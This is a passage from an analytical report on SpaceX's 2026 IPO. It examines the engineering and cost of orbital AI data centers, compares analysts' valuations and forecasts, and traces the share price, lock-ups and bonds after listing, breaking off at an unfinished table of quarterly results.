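Free sunlight would also save much less than the chips cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that electricity for US data centers costs $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt, or about $2,900 to $15,000 over a satellite's five-year life. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts and costs $30,000 to $40,000, by Space Insider's estimate. SpaceX must therefore pay $43,000 to $57,000 per kilowatt for chips, whether it puts them in orbit or on the ground.

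SpaceX plans to use Sun-synchronous orbits, which can avoid the Earth's shadow almost entirely by following the line between day and night, known as a dawn-dusk orbit. Space Insider objects that satellites would need heavy batteries, but it assumes an orbit tilted 53 degrees to the equator, where a satellite would need them because it spends about 35% of each orbit in shadow. Turyshev calculates that even in a dawn-dusk orbit, one megawatt of computing needs about 5,600 square meters of solar panels, most of a soccer field.

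### Cooling

Computers are hard to cool in orbit, even though space is cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Nearly all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat, so a one-megawatt data center has to radiate about a megawatt.

The heat a surface gives off depends on the fourth power of its absolute temperature. For a flat radiator with two exposed sides at 60°C (333 kelvin) and an emissivity of 0.9, meaning that it radiates 90% as well as a perfect emitter, the calculation is:

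2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 1,250 watts per square meter

One megawatt therefore needs about 800 square meters of radiator. This assumes the radiator absorbs no heat, but a real one absorbs sunlight, light reflected from the Earth, and the Earth's own heat. If the absorbed heat equals 20% of what the radiator emits, the area rises to 1,000 square meters. At 40%, it rises to more than 1,300.

Turyshev's base case has a much larger radiator area, 2,500 square meters per megawatt, partly because his formula treats the radiator as having one effective side. He also allows for structures that block some of the radiator's view of space, absorbed heat, and the power that the rest of the satellite uses.

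A hotter radiator can be smaller. Raising its temperature from 77°C to 112°C would cut its area by about a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and hotter chips are less efficient and wear out sooner.

Cooling is still possible, but the weight of the radiators is a problem. Turyshev uses a figure of 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter, including pipes and protection against tiny meteoroids. At that weight, even the ideal 800 square meters would weigh 1.6 to 8 metric tons, while SpaceX's target for the entire one-megawatt system is 10 tons. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose heat pipes and radiators but leave the design to later work.

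### Radiation, repair and replacement

Google engineers tested one of the company's AI chips and its host server in a proton beam. They expected the chip to absorb about 750 rads, a unit of radiation dose, over five years in orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum. The memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000 rads.

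This is encouraging, but the margin depends on the shielding. For a similar orbit, Turyshev gives a dose of about 5,000 rads over five years behind only a few millimeters of aluminum, well above the level at which the memory showed problems. Thicker shielding would solve this but add weight.

Radiation also causes silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong result without warning. The test results imply about nine a year per chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider that rate acceptable for answering users' questions, where it would corrupt roughly one answer in three million. Training is harder because thousands of chips work on the same calculation, and a cluster of 10,000 would have about ten silent errors an hour. The Google team says the effect on training needs more study.

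SpaceX went too far when it told investors that nobody had operated or even attempted to operate AI computing in orbit. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a technical review from August, draws on case studies of computing in orbit, but it concludes that many challenges remain before such systems can be reliable at scale.

A technician can replace a failed chip on Earth, but in orbit the operator has to launch spares or accept the loss. SpaceX plans to test hardware before launch to remove weak parts, and to move work from failed satellites to others. It also warns that its satellites will wear out before the computers inside them do, so it may have to discard working chips.

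Turyshev estimates what these losses cost. If a fraction λ of the satellites fails each year and the planned life is T years, each unit of computing delivered costs λT / (1 − e^(−λT)) times as much. Losing 10% a year over five years raises the cost by 27%, and losing 20% a year raises it by 58%. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year while those in orbit stay the same, the 27% increase becomes 93%. Chips in a ground data center age too, but the owner can replace them in the same building.

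### Links between satellites and to the ground

SpaceX says Starlink has already "solved the hardest part" of developing computing satellites, partly because its satellites communicate by laser. That experience is valuable, but Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits per second, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a cluster training large models would need 100 times as much on each link, about 10 terabits per second.

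Their solution is to fly the satellites very close together, because a laser beam spreads out and weakens with distance. They model 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, with some neighbors only 100 to 200 meters apart, and find that holding the formation should take only modest fuel. In the laboratory, they sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short distance. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026), a design study from October, also proposes flying satellites in formation in dawn-dusk orbits.

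SpaceX can avoid much of this difficulty by starting with inference (answering users' requests), which it says would suit the satellites. If a model fits on one satellite, that satellite can answer requests without exchanging much data with its neighbors.

The link to the ground sets another limit. Turyshev considers a one-megawatt satellite with a single 200-gigabit laser link to the ground. Because the satellite's orbit and clouds would make the link usable only part of the time, it could exchange about 15 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing. That is plenty for text, since a page takes up only a few kilobytes, but it would rule out services that constantly move large files to and from Earth. SpaceX has an advantage because it can send data through Starlink's existing network.

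### Launch cost per kilowatt

Launch cost per kilowatt is the launch price per kilogram multiplied by the number of kilograms per kilowatt. If each kilowatt requires 10 kilograms, launching it costs $27,000 at $2,700 per kilogram and $2,000 at $200 per kilogram.

The $2,700 figure is for the first Falcon 9 in 2010 and comes from SpaceX's prospectus, which attributes it to NASA. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 for a Falcon 9 today. That is the price customers pay. They cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin is as high as 75%, so its own cost could be as low as about $900. Space Insider reports industry estimates of $900 to $1,000 for Starship.

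| Satellite weight per kilowatt | At $2,700 per kg | At $1,000 per kg | At $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (SpaceX's target) | $27,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 kg (about the same as a current Starlink satellite) | $54,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 40 kg (Turyshev's working figure) | $108,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 59 kg (the top of his range) | $159,300 | $59,000 | $11,800 |

On Earth, a data center's building, cooling and electrical equipment cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding electricity, according to Turyshev. At a launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, a satellite weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt would cost $10,000 per kilowatt to launch, which could compete. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch alone would cost as much as the highest ground estimate. The satellite's weight therefore matters as much as the launch price per kilogram, although it gets much less attention.

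Turyshev's total of 34 to 59 kilograms consists of about 29 kilograms of solar panels, batteries and radiators, plus the rest of the spacecraft. He bases his figures on the performance of existing hardware, so SpaceX could beat them with lighter designs. Space Insider says modern solar panels produce about 300 watts per kilogram, which works out to 3.3 kilograms per kilowatt. The lightest radiator in the cooling example would add 1.6 kilograms, leaving about 5 kilograms for everything else.

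That weight limit is very tight. Space Insider puts a standard Nvidia server at 16.3 kilograms per chip. Even if the rest of the server uses as much power as the chips, the whole server weighs more than 11 kilograms per kilowatt before SpaceX adds solar panels. SpaceX would have to strip the servers down and get nearly the best available performance from every other part.

### Does the whole satellite pay?

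SpaceX also has to build the satellites, so a low launch price is not enough. Turyshev says an orbital data center can compete for ordinary work on Earth only if:

(launch cost + construction cost per kg) × kg per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ cost of ground infrastructure per kilowatt

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, even before counting communications and operations. Falcon 9's current public launch price per kilogram is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. At SpaceX's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit would be $1,000 to $4,000 per kilogram.

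SpaceX's accounts show that its connectivity segment spent $4.2 billion on capital projects in 2025. All the company's launches that year put 2,213 metric tons into orbit, so the spending came to about $1,900 per kilogram. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of the spending probably went on ground equipment and some of the mass belonged to customers. If SpaceX built and launched computing satellites at that cost, those weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt could compete, but those weighing 40 would be far too expensive.

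Agüera y Arcas and colleagues sound more optimistic, but they compare only the launch cost of a Starlink satellite, spread over five years, with a data center's electricity bill. Launch costs $14,700 a year per kilowatt at $3,600 per kilogram, but $810 at $200 per kilogram, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that US operators pay for power. They leave out the cost of making the satellite and the cost of the data center building on Earth, and say their comparison is not a full economic analysis.

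The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even at Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch at $200 per kilogram would cost $1,600 a year per kilowatt, still within Google's range. The main problem at that launch price would be building the satellites cheaply enough, because Turyshev's limit, less the $200 for launch, would leave $50 to $800 per kilogram for construction.

Space Insider puts the launch cost per chip at $74,000 on Falcon 9 and $1,600 on Starship, assuming a Starship price of $100 per kilogram. This exaggerates the difference, because the Falcon 9 figure divides the price of a whole rocket among 1,000 chips, while the Starship figure counts only the weight of the servers. The Falcon 9 figure would be about $53,000 if it were also calculated by weight. Neither weight-based figure includes the panels and radiators.

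Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, a consultancy note written with the help of AI, is the most favorable outside view and the least useful. In an optimistic scenario, it describes a possible $1 trillion market for orbital computing by 2030, but it shows no cost calculation and acknowledges that data centers in orbit are currently much more expensive. A market that large by 2030 is hard to believe, since SpaceX does not expect to launch its first computing satellites before 2028.

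Turyshev thinks some orbital computing could make sense early on. A satellite that photographs the Earth could process its images on board and send down only the useful parts, and the operator of a communications network could add some computing to satellites it already needs. SpaceX is well placed to add computing to communications satellites, but both uses are much smaller businesses than replacing data centers on Earth.

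### Whether Starship can reach $200

The Google team's forecast of $200 per kilogram by about 2035 assumes that SpaceX's lowest launch price will keep falling by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles. The forecast starts with Falcon Heavy, at about $1,800 per kilogram, when SpaceX had launched about 400 metric tons. Reaching $200 would take nearly ten more doublings, bringing the total to roughly 370,000 tons. A Starship carrying 200 tons per flight would need about 1,800 flights to launch that much, or 180 a year for ten years.

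The version of Starship that SpaceX introduced in May 2026 is designed to carry 100 tons, so it would need twice as many flights. SpaceX's launch price also seems to have fallen more slowly than the curve predicts. By March 2026 the company had launched about 7,400 tons, more than four doublings from the starting point, which should have brought the price down to about $700, but it had put no cheaper rocket into service since Falcon Heavy in 2018. Prices tend to drop sharply when a new rocket arrives, so Starship could still bring the price down to the curve.

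Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also estimated the cost from the design of a planned later version of Starship. Their estimate is about $460 per kilogram if each vehicle flies once, less than $60 if SpaceX uses the parts ten times, and less than $15 if it uses them 100 times. On these figures, SpaceX could get well below $200 per kilogram without meeting its most ambitious targets, but it would have to recover and refly the whole rocket. SpaceX itself has told investors that computing satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling".

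By June 1, 2026, SpaceX had invested more than $15 billion in Starship and flown 12 tests, none of which had delivered a working payload to orbit. It had caught a returning booster with the arms of its launch tower, an important step toward reuse, but still listed a durable heat shield and rapid refurbishment among its main challenges. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, classed the May flight as a mishap, so SpaceX had to satisfy the agency on safety before flying again. The company would also need an FAA waiver to bring Starship back from orbit to its launch site.

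SpaceX's long-term goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take 10,000 flights of the current Starship annually, or 27 a day, if the satellites meet the weight target. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it would take 40,000 flights. SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, counting all its rockets.

SpaceX's prospectus lists orbital computing among the projects that "may not achieve commercial viability". SpaceX also warns that cheaper power on Earth, for example from advances in nuclear energy, could weaken the case for it even if the satellites work, and that existing data centers could meet demand if AI grows more slowly. The FCC approved the satellites in November 2026, and SpaceX's earliest date for deploying them was 2028.

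## Estimating what the company was worth

Investors had to accept or refuse a price for SpaceX in December 2025 and again in June 2026. Starship was still in testing, nobody was sure how large Starlink could become, and investors would not find out until 2028 whether computing in orbit was profitable. Outsiders compared both prices with SpaceX's current revenue, the growth it would need to justify them, and separate estimates of what each of its businesses was worth.

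### Price against revenue

The December valuation of $800 billion was about 52 times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's launch and Starlink businesses, and 212 times their operating profit. The IPO valuation of $1.77 trillion was about 95 times 2025 revenue, including xAI's.

Other published multiples differ because they are based on different prices and revenue figures. Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Morningstar got 94 in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, using a rounded price of $1.75 trillion. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, got 81 in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, which he wrote before SpaceX had published its accounts. Granda (2026) at PitchBook, which Morningstar owns, got 47.8 in *SpaceX Update* by using a forecast of 2026 revenue.

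| Multiple | Price | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | $800 billion | $15.5 billion (2025, without xAI) | December sale |
| 67 | $1.25 trillion | $18.7 billion (2025, with xAI) | Merger value |
| 81 | $1.25 trillion | $15.5 billion (2025, without xAI) | Damodaran |
| 94 | $1.75 trillion | $18.7 billion (2025, with xAI) | Owens and colleagues |
| 95 | $1.77 trillion | $18.7 billion (2025, with xAI) | IPO price |
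| 112 | $1.75 trillion | $15.6 billion (2025, without xAI) | Damodaran |
| 47.8 | $1.79 trillion | $37.5 billion (2026 forecast) | Granda |
| 5.5 | $1.75 trillion | About $320 billion (2035 forecast) | Damodaran |

Damodaran's ratios of 81 and 112 are too high because he divided a price that included xAI by revenue that excluded almost all of xAI's. The last two rows have the opposite problem because they use forecast revenue, and a forecast of fast growth makes any price look small. Buyers and skeptics disagree about that forecast. Damodaran predicted that bullish analysts would use future revenue because it makes the price look smaller.

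SpaceX was very expensive relative to its past revenue. Owens and colleagues found that Meta had listed at 22 times revenue, Amazon at 18, Tesla at 17, Google at 12 and Microsoft at 4. Even SpaceX's December multiple was more than twice Meta's.

In December, three days after Johnsen's letter, Trefis' investment note *Why On Earth Is SpaceX Worth $800 Billion?* (2025) called the price "a forward bet on dominance" that current earnings alone could not support. It pointed to SpaceX's dominance in launch, but that business grew by less than 8% in 2025. Sathiaseelan (2026), in a paper for Cambridge Judge Business School, argues that the launch business is too small to support SpaceX's later valuation, and that investors were betting on what cheap launches make possible, especially Starlink.

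A high multiple doesn't prove that a price is wrong, though. After SpaceX published its accounts, Damodaran (2026) wrote in *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* that it was "lazy and unconvincing" to reject the company for its losses or its revenue multiple alone. Young companies often look expensive until they grow. The important question is how much growth the buyer has already paid for, which is fairly easy to calculate.

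### Working backward from the price

Suppose an investor who pays $800 billion for the company wants a return of 10% a year for ten years. The company must then be worth $800 billion × 1.10¹⁰, or about $2.1 trillion, in 2035. If the market values it at 25 times earnings by then, it must earn $83 billion a year. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $330 billion. As a formula:

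revenue needed = price today × (1 + return)¹⁰ ÷ (earnings multiple × profit margin)

SpaceX's revenue would have to grow by 36% a year for ten years from $15.5 billion. At a valuation of $1.77 trillion, the same steps lead to a value of $4.6 trillion after ten years, with earnings of $184 billion and revenue of about $735 billion. Revenue would have to grow by 44% a year from $18.7 billion to reach that level. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

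| Assumption | Revenue needed and yearly growth at $800 billion | Revenue needed and yearly growth at $1.77 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $332 billion, 36% | $735 billion, 44% |
| 40% profit margin instead of 25% | $207 billion, 30% | $459 billion, 38% |
| 15% yearly return instead of 10% | $518 billion, 42% | $1,146 billion, 51% |
| 2% more shares each year | $405 billion, 39% | $895 billion, 47% |

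Raising the earnings multiple from 25 to 40 has the same effect as raising the margin to 40%. An investor in a company this risky would normally want more than 10% a year, so the third row may be the fairest.

The launch and Starlink businesses together grew by about 36% in 2025. The December buyers therefore needed SpaceX to keep growing at that rate for ten more years. Its growth had averaged more than 60% a year since 2021, when Damodaran puts its revenue at just over $2 billion. But it had already slowed, and growth rates nearly always fall as companies get bigger. The IPO buyers needed faster growth from a larger base. The $735 billion in revenue they needed is about what Amazon took in over the four quarters before the IPO, the most of any US company.

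David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, did a similar calculation and got an even higher figure. He found that a $1.75 trillion valuation required revenue of $1.1 trillion by 2035, or growth of 50% a year (Tully, 2026, *SpaceX needs to grow at a rate no company has ever achieved*). Fortune estimated that this would give investors a return of about 10%. In the final year alone, SpaceX would have to add about $360 billion of revenue, four times what Nvidia, the fastest grower, added between 2024 and 2025.

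Trainer's revenue figure of $1.1 trillion is about 50% more than the $735 billion calculated above, though the price and the return are almost the same, because his figures imply that the company would sell for about four times revenue in 2035 rather than just over six. Reasonable people could choose either multiple. Owens and colleagues used profit instead, and found that at 25 times earnings SpaceX would need an operating profit of $227 billion in 2035, sixty times what launch and Starlink earned in 2025. In all three calculations, SpaceX would have to be at least about as large as the world's biggest company today.

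### Adding up the parts

A valuation by parts starts from the company's businesses rather than its price. The analyst forecasts each business's cash flows and discounts them to what they are worth today. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require.

Damodaran built his model on market size, market share and profit margin. He expects the launch market to grow from $30 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2036, with SpaceX holding 70% of it. He expects satellite internet to grow from $15 billion to $160 billion, with Starlink keeping 75%. He assumed $80 billion of revenue from AI in his first version and added $50 billion for new businesses such as space travel. The model valued SpaceX at $1.22 trillion. He also ran it ten thousand times with varied inputs and got a median of $1.29 trillion. A value of $1.75 trillion or even $2 trillion fell within the range, but a buyer at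 that price would have little left to gain.

The prospectus led him to revise his AI assumptions substantially, but his total valuation barely changed. He doubled his estimate of AI revenue to $160 billion because SpaceX clearly wanted to sell to businesses, then cut the operating margin from 45% to 25% because competition was squeezing profits. (His first essay gives the original margin as 50%.) Together, these changes raised his estimate of AI operating profit from $36 billion to $40 billion. With the IPO proceeds included, he valued the shares at about $1.3 trillion, or roughly $100 each.

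Morningstar first valued the company at $780 billion, in *When Unicorns Fly*. Quartz (2026) breaks this down into $611 billion for launch and Starlink and $170 billion for AI. On June 8 Owens and colleagues published a fuller model that valued the company at about $830 billion, or $63 a share, including $203 billion for AI.

For AI they averaged three scenarios, weighted by how likely they thought each one was:

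| Scenario | Chance | Orbital data centers | Value of AI | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 7% | A fifth of AI computing capacity by 2040, outside China and Russia | $1,370 billion | $154 |
| Minimum viable product | 50% | About 4% of capacity | $284 billion | $70 |
| No Go | 43% | SpaceX gives up around 2028 | −$82 billion | $41 |

An investor using these scenarios would have to give the Moonshot a 77% chance and failure no chance to reach $135 a share. The Moonshot may also be too generous. Owens and colleagues assume 59,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each by 2035, or 5.9 gigawatts in total, but they base their $225 billion revenue estimate on 11.6 gigawatts. At 5.9 gigawatts, revenue would be about half as much.

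Morningstar is often quoted as the leading skeptic of this IPO, but even its lowest case, the No Go scenario, assumes that Starship works. The rocket had not delivered a payload when the shares went on sale. In all three scenarios, SpaceX flies 340 Starship missions in 2035 and reuses 85% of the hardware.

The next table compares the two models. Launch revenue comes from Morningstar's *SpaceX*, and the Starlink figures are the Morningstar total minus launch and AI.

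| | Damodaran, 2036 | Morningstar's middle scenario, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch: revenue, operating margin | $70 billion, 45% | $18 billion, 20% |
| Starlink: revenue, operating margin | $120 billion, 60% | About $85 billion, about 67% |
| AI: revenue, operating margin | $160 billion, 25% | $75 billion, 25% |
| New businesses: revenue, operating margin | $50 billion, 30% | None |
| Discount rate | 8.37% | 9.3% |
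| Value of the company | About $1.3 trillion | About $830 billion (all three scenarios) |

The difference in discount rates may explain more than half of the gap. If cash flows grow by 4% a year after 2035, moving from Damodaran's rate to Morningstar's cuts the value of those later years by about a quarter, and most of SpaceX's value lies in them. Damodaran's rate is close to the median for US companies. He argues that SpaceX's risks are mostly specific to the company, so an investor who holds many stocks can spread them. His argument is standard finance theory, but the rate is lenient for a company that plans to put data centers in orbit.

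These models are also a check on the December price, which covered only launch and Starlink. Morningstar valued those two businesses at $611 billion in its first report and at about $40 a share, or roughly $520 billion, in its second. Damodaran did not publish a separate value for them, but they supply about 65% of the operating profit in his updated forecast, and 65% of his $1.22 trillion valuation is about $800 billion. This estimate is rough, and he made his forecast half a year after the sale. Still, it suggests that a careful analyst could defend $800 billion, though the price was high, while neither model supports $1.77 trillion.

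### The optimists' case

Goldman Sachs, the lead bank, had the most optimistic forecast of 2030 revenue, at $474 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters relayed but could not confirm. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs Predicts SpaceX Revenue Will Surge 100X By 2030* (2026) breaks this down into $322 billion from AI, $144 billion from Starlink and $8.3 billion from rockets. The hundredfold increase in the headline applies only to AI revenue, and total revenue would rise about 25 times. Morgan Stanley forecast $319 billion for 2030 and $3.3 trillion for 2040, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX’s $3.3 Trillion Revenue Forecast Depends on Creating New Markets* (2026).

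If either bank's forecast is right, the IPO price was not high. SpaceX's revenue would need to grow by only 9% a year after 2030 to get from Goldman's $474 billion to the $735 billion in the backward calculation, or by 18% a year from Morgan Stanley's figure. Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to reach in 2030 the revenue that Damodaran's first model projected for 2036.

Both banks were selling the shares, so their forecasts need outside support. The best comes from Granda, who values launch and Starlink alone at about $1.5 trillion, nearly twice the December price. Starlink produced virtually all of SpaceX's free cash flow in 2025. Its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and similar items were 63% of revenue, higher than at any telecom or satellite company he follows. The $1.5 trillion excludes AI, which the Anthropic and Google contracts had already made the largest business in his 2026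 forecast. He estimates that renting out all the capacity SpaceX planned could bring in close to $60 billion a year, but he left that out of his valuation. With the shares at $192.50 a few days after the IPO, he concluded that investors were "not obviously overpaying."

His valuation method is weaker than his description of Starlink. He compares revenue multiples among similar companies after adjusting them for growth, and he gets $1.5 trillion only by placing SpaceX above 90% of its peers. At the median, launch and Starlink would be worth about $480 billion. Without the growth adjustment, the median gives $289 billion for the whole company, including AI. The 63% margin also excludes depreciation, a large cost for a company that must keep replacing satellites. Starlink's operating margin, which accounts for depreciation, was 39% in 2025.

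Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *SpaceX's record IPO has Wall Street torn* that Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, made a different case. Ives put the chance that SpaceX would merge with Tesla at more than 80% and called the combination a possible "holy grail" that would give Musk control of more of the AI industry. But a merger would not increase SpaceX's own cash flows, so the prospect of one is more a reason for excitement than for paying $135.

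### The skeptics' case

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote on his Substack that nothing in the S-1 suggested a value of even $1 trillion. He expected any gains after the IPO to come from hype and the mechanics of trading. He may be right about the trading, but he gave no calculation to support his claim about value, while Damodaran read the same document and estimated $1.3 trillion.

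Jim Chanos, known for betting on falling share prices, objected that xAI had gone from building leading AI models to renting out processors, which he called a commodity business that markets value much less highly. If SpaceX's computing business were valued at 11.4 times revenue, like the median AI infrastructure company in Granda's comparison, it would be worth $187 billion on his 2026 forecast. That is close to Morningstar's $203 billion and below the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for xAI. With the growth adjustment, Granda's median for the same business is $1.2 trillion. Most of that value therefore depends on treating a jump in revenue, which came largely from two contracts, as the start of a trend.

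Chanos's objection seems the strongest of these because it holds even if Grok, Starlink and Starship all succeed. SpaceX could rent out every chip it owns and still be worth far less than $1.77 trillion if other companies can buy the same chips and rent them at the same price. The best reply is that few companies can build data centers as quickly as SpaceX, and customers were paying heavily for capacity in 2026. Granda accepts this reply but calls the resulting premium a bet that the shortage will last.

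### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is mostly about AI after 2027. Goldman and Morningstar had nearly the same forecast for 2026, as the table shows, but their later forecasts diverged.

| AI revenue, in $ billions | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 15.6 | 34.5 | 322 | – |
| Morningstar, Moonshot | 15.7 | 24.2 | 32.1 | 253.4 |
| Morningstar, minimum viable product | 15.7 | 23.6 | 18.9 | 75 |
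| Morningstar, No Go | 15.7 | 22.6 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

Goldman's figure for 2030 is ten times Morningstar's best case. Orbital computing cannot explain much of this difference, since it would barely have started by then. Goldman must be counting on ground-based data centers, business software, or both. If all $322 billion came from renting out chips, SpaceX would need more than 21 contracts the size of Anthropic's. In Morningstar's middle scenario, AI revenue falls between 2028 and 2030, presumably because the existing contracts run out in 2029.

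Analysts disagree less about Starlink than its importance would suggest. Outlook Business reports that Goldman and the investment bank Evercore both expect connectivity revenue of more than $140 billion by 2030. Damodaran forecasts $120 billion in 2036, and Morningstar forecasts about $85 billion in 2035. These forecasts differ widely, but even the lowest is more than seven times the 2025 level. All of them may be too optimistic. Damodaran notes that Starlink's monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $99 in 2024 to $66 in early 2026, while the number of subscribers doubled in a year. At $66 a month, Starlink would need about 150 million subscribers to bring in $120 billion a year, compared with 10.3 million in March 2026, although sales to phone companies and governments would supply part of that revenue.

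The optimistic forecasts also assume that SpaceX will raise a lot of outside capital. Morgan Stanley expects it to need about $84 billion a year from 2027 to 2034, and Goldman expects it to borrow about $270 billion by 2030, according to Axios. Raising Morgan Stanley's total of about $670 billion entirely by selling shares at the IPO price would increase the number of shares by 38%, or about 4% a year, which is twice the rate in the backward calculation. Borrowing would avoid issuing those shares, but lenders get paid before shareholders do. Either way, shareholders can earn a poor return even if the forecasts of SpaceX's 2035 revenue are right.

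The company's value also depends on when its profits arrive. Granda checked 41 SpaceX commitments that had a clear outcome and found that the company eventually met 66% of them, but only 17% on time. The late ones were 2.2 years late on average. For an investor who wants 10% a year, a two-year delay makes the same profits worth 17% less today. Granda advises adding two years to any date SpaceX gives. That advice applies especially to Musk's June prediction of $1 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 or 2031, which is at least twice Goldman's forecast for 2030.

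By October, forecasts of SpaceX's 2026 AI revenue looked too low. The company took in $7.6 billion from AI in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), nearly half of what Goldman and Morningstar had each expected for the whole year. Some of that revenue came from Cursor, which SpaceX had bought since the IPO. Morningstar raised its estimate of SpaceX's value, but Owens (2026), in *SpaceX Earnings*, still called the stock significantly overvalued. A week later, Owens wrote that data center revenue was growing fast but that whether it would last was still unclear.

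## Judging the offering by what followed

SpaceX's shares opened at $150 on June 12, 2026, and closed at $160.95, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks gain ground as SpaceX debuts* (2026). The first-day gain of 19% matched the average that IPO researcher Jay Ritter had cited beforehand. The gain came to $16.6 billion on the 638.9 million shares SpaceX sold.

Two trading days later, on June 16, the shares reached their record close of $211.39. They had fallen back to $160 by July 6, and they closed below the $135 IPO price on every trading day from July 24 to August 6. Carter (2026) reports in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* that they closed at $132.01 on December 4.

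| Date | Share price | Buyer at $84.20 in December 2025 | Buyer at $135 in the IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, first close | $160.95 | +91% | +19% |
| June 16, record close | $211.39 | +151% | +57% |
| Around the end of July | About $105 | +25% | −22% |
| December 4 | $132.01 | +57% | −2% |

The December buyers' 151% gain was only on paper, because pre-IPO shareholders could not start selling until August. By then the price had dropped by about half. An IPO buyer who sold in the first week could have made more than one who held on.

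The IPO buyers' small loss was close to the whole market's. The S&P 500 fell just over 1%, from about 7,394 the day before SpaceX listed to 7,298 on November 27, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). An investor in an index fund would have done about as well with far less risk.

### Scarce shares and index funds

The IPO put less than 5% of SpaceX on the market, so a modest rise in demand could move the price a lot. Some of that demand was guaranteed, because funds that track an index have to buy its members at whatever price the market sets. In March, Nasdaq had changed its rules to let a very large new company join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, instead of at least three months. SpaceX had made early entry a condition of listing on Nasdaq.

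Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, expected index funds to buy $30 billion to $50 billion of SpaceX stock. At the first day's closing price, that would be 30% to 50% of the shares SpaceX had sold. Nasdaq limited the effect by giving SpaceX a lower index weight than its full market value would justify, and S&P refused to relax its rules for the S&P 500, which require a company to be profitable.

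The Nasdaq-100 funds were due to buy in early July, three weeks after the record close. Traders may have bought in June to sell to the funds later, which would explain why the price peaked so early and fell after the funds bought. Michael Burry had predicted that any gains would come from hype and the mechanics of trading, and the first six weeks fit his prediction well. But technology stocks were also falling in July, so index buying can't explain the whole pattern.

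### The lock-up and the bonds

SpaceX staggered its lock-up so that most existing holders could sell part of their stock after each set of quarterly results and the rest after 180 days, while Musk had to wait 366 days. Brown (2026) reported in *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* that the first release, on August 6, could more than quadruple the number of shares available to trade.

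Holders could have sold about 469 million more shares in August if the price had closed at least 30% above $135 on five of the previous ten trading days. The price never came close, so those shares stayed locked until December.

On October 22 about 1.3 billion more shares became available to sell, and the price fell about 9%. The extra supply is an obvious explanation, but the large increase in spending that SpaceX had announced two days earlier may also have contributed. The final release for most holders, of up to 797.6 million shares, is due after the market closes on December 8. Carter calculates that this is more than eight days of normal trading.

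After that, up to 5.8 billion shares will be free to trade, about nine times as many as SpaceX sold in the IPO. The other 7.8 billion, including all of Musk's, stay locked up into 2027. Holders who can sell may not want to, but the shortage of tradable shares that helped push the price up in June has largely ended.

The effect of SpaceX's first bond sale is harder to see. The company told analysts on its August 4 webcast that it had borrowed $25 billion later in June at an average interest rate of 5.855% (SpaceX, 2026). It used part of the money to repay the $20 billion bridge loan from its IPO banks. The bonds cost about $1.5 billion a year in interest, a small sum beside the $100 billion of cash and securities the company held at the end of June. Shareholders have more reason to worry about future borrowing. Analysts expect debt of $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut.

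### A bad autumn for AI stocks

SpaceX's own news explains only some of the changes in its share price since October. Reuters reported on November 27 that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. SpaceX shares rose 6% that day as AI stocks recovered, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Rise 6% as U.S. Trading Resumes After Thanksgiving* (2026).

A week later AI stocks fell again. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributed the fall to doubts that AI would earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips much as SpaceX does, was down 12% that afternoon. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5%. High yields hurt a company like SpaceX more than most because much of its expected profit is many years away.

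Investors also had to consider a merger with Tesla. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the companies could agree on an all-stock deal by the end of the year. The terms were still unsettled on December 3, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). If SpaceX pays for Tesla with new shares, its existing shareholders could gain or lose substantially, depending on how many shares it issues for each Tesla share.

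### Two quarters of results

SpaceX grew much faster after the IPO than before it.

| 2026, in $ billions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
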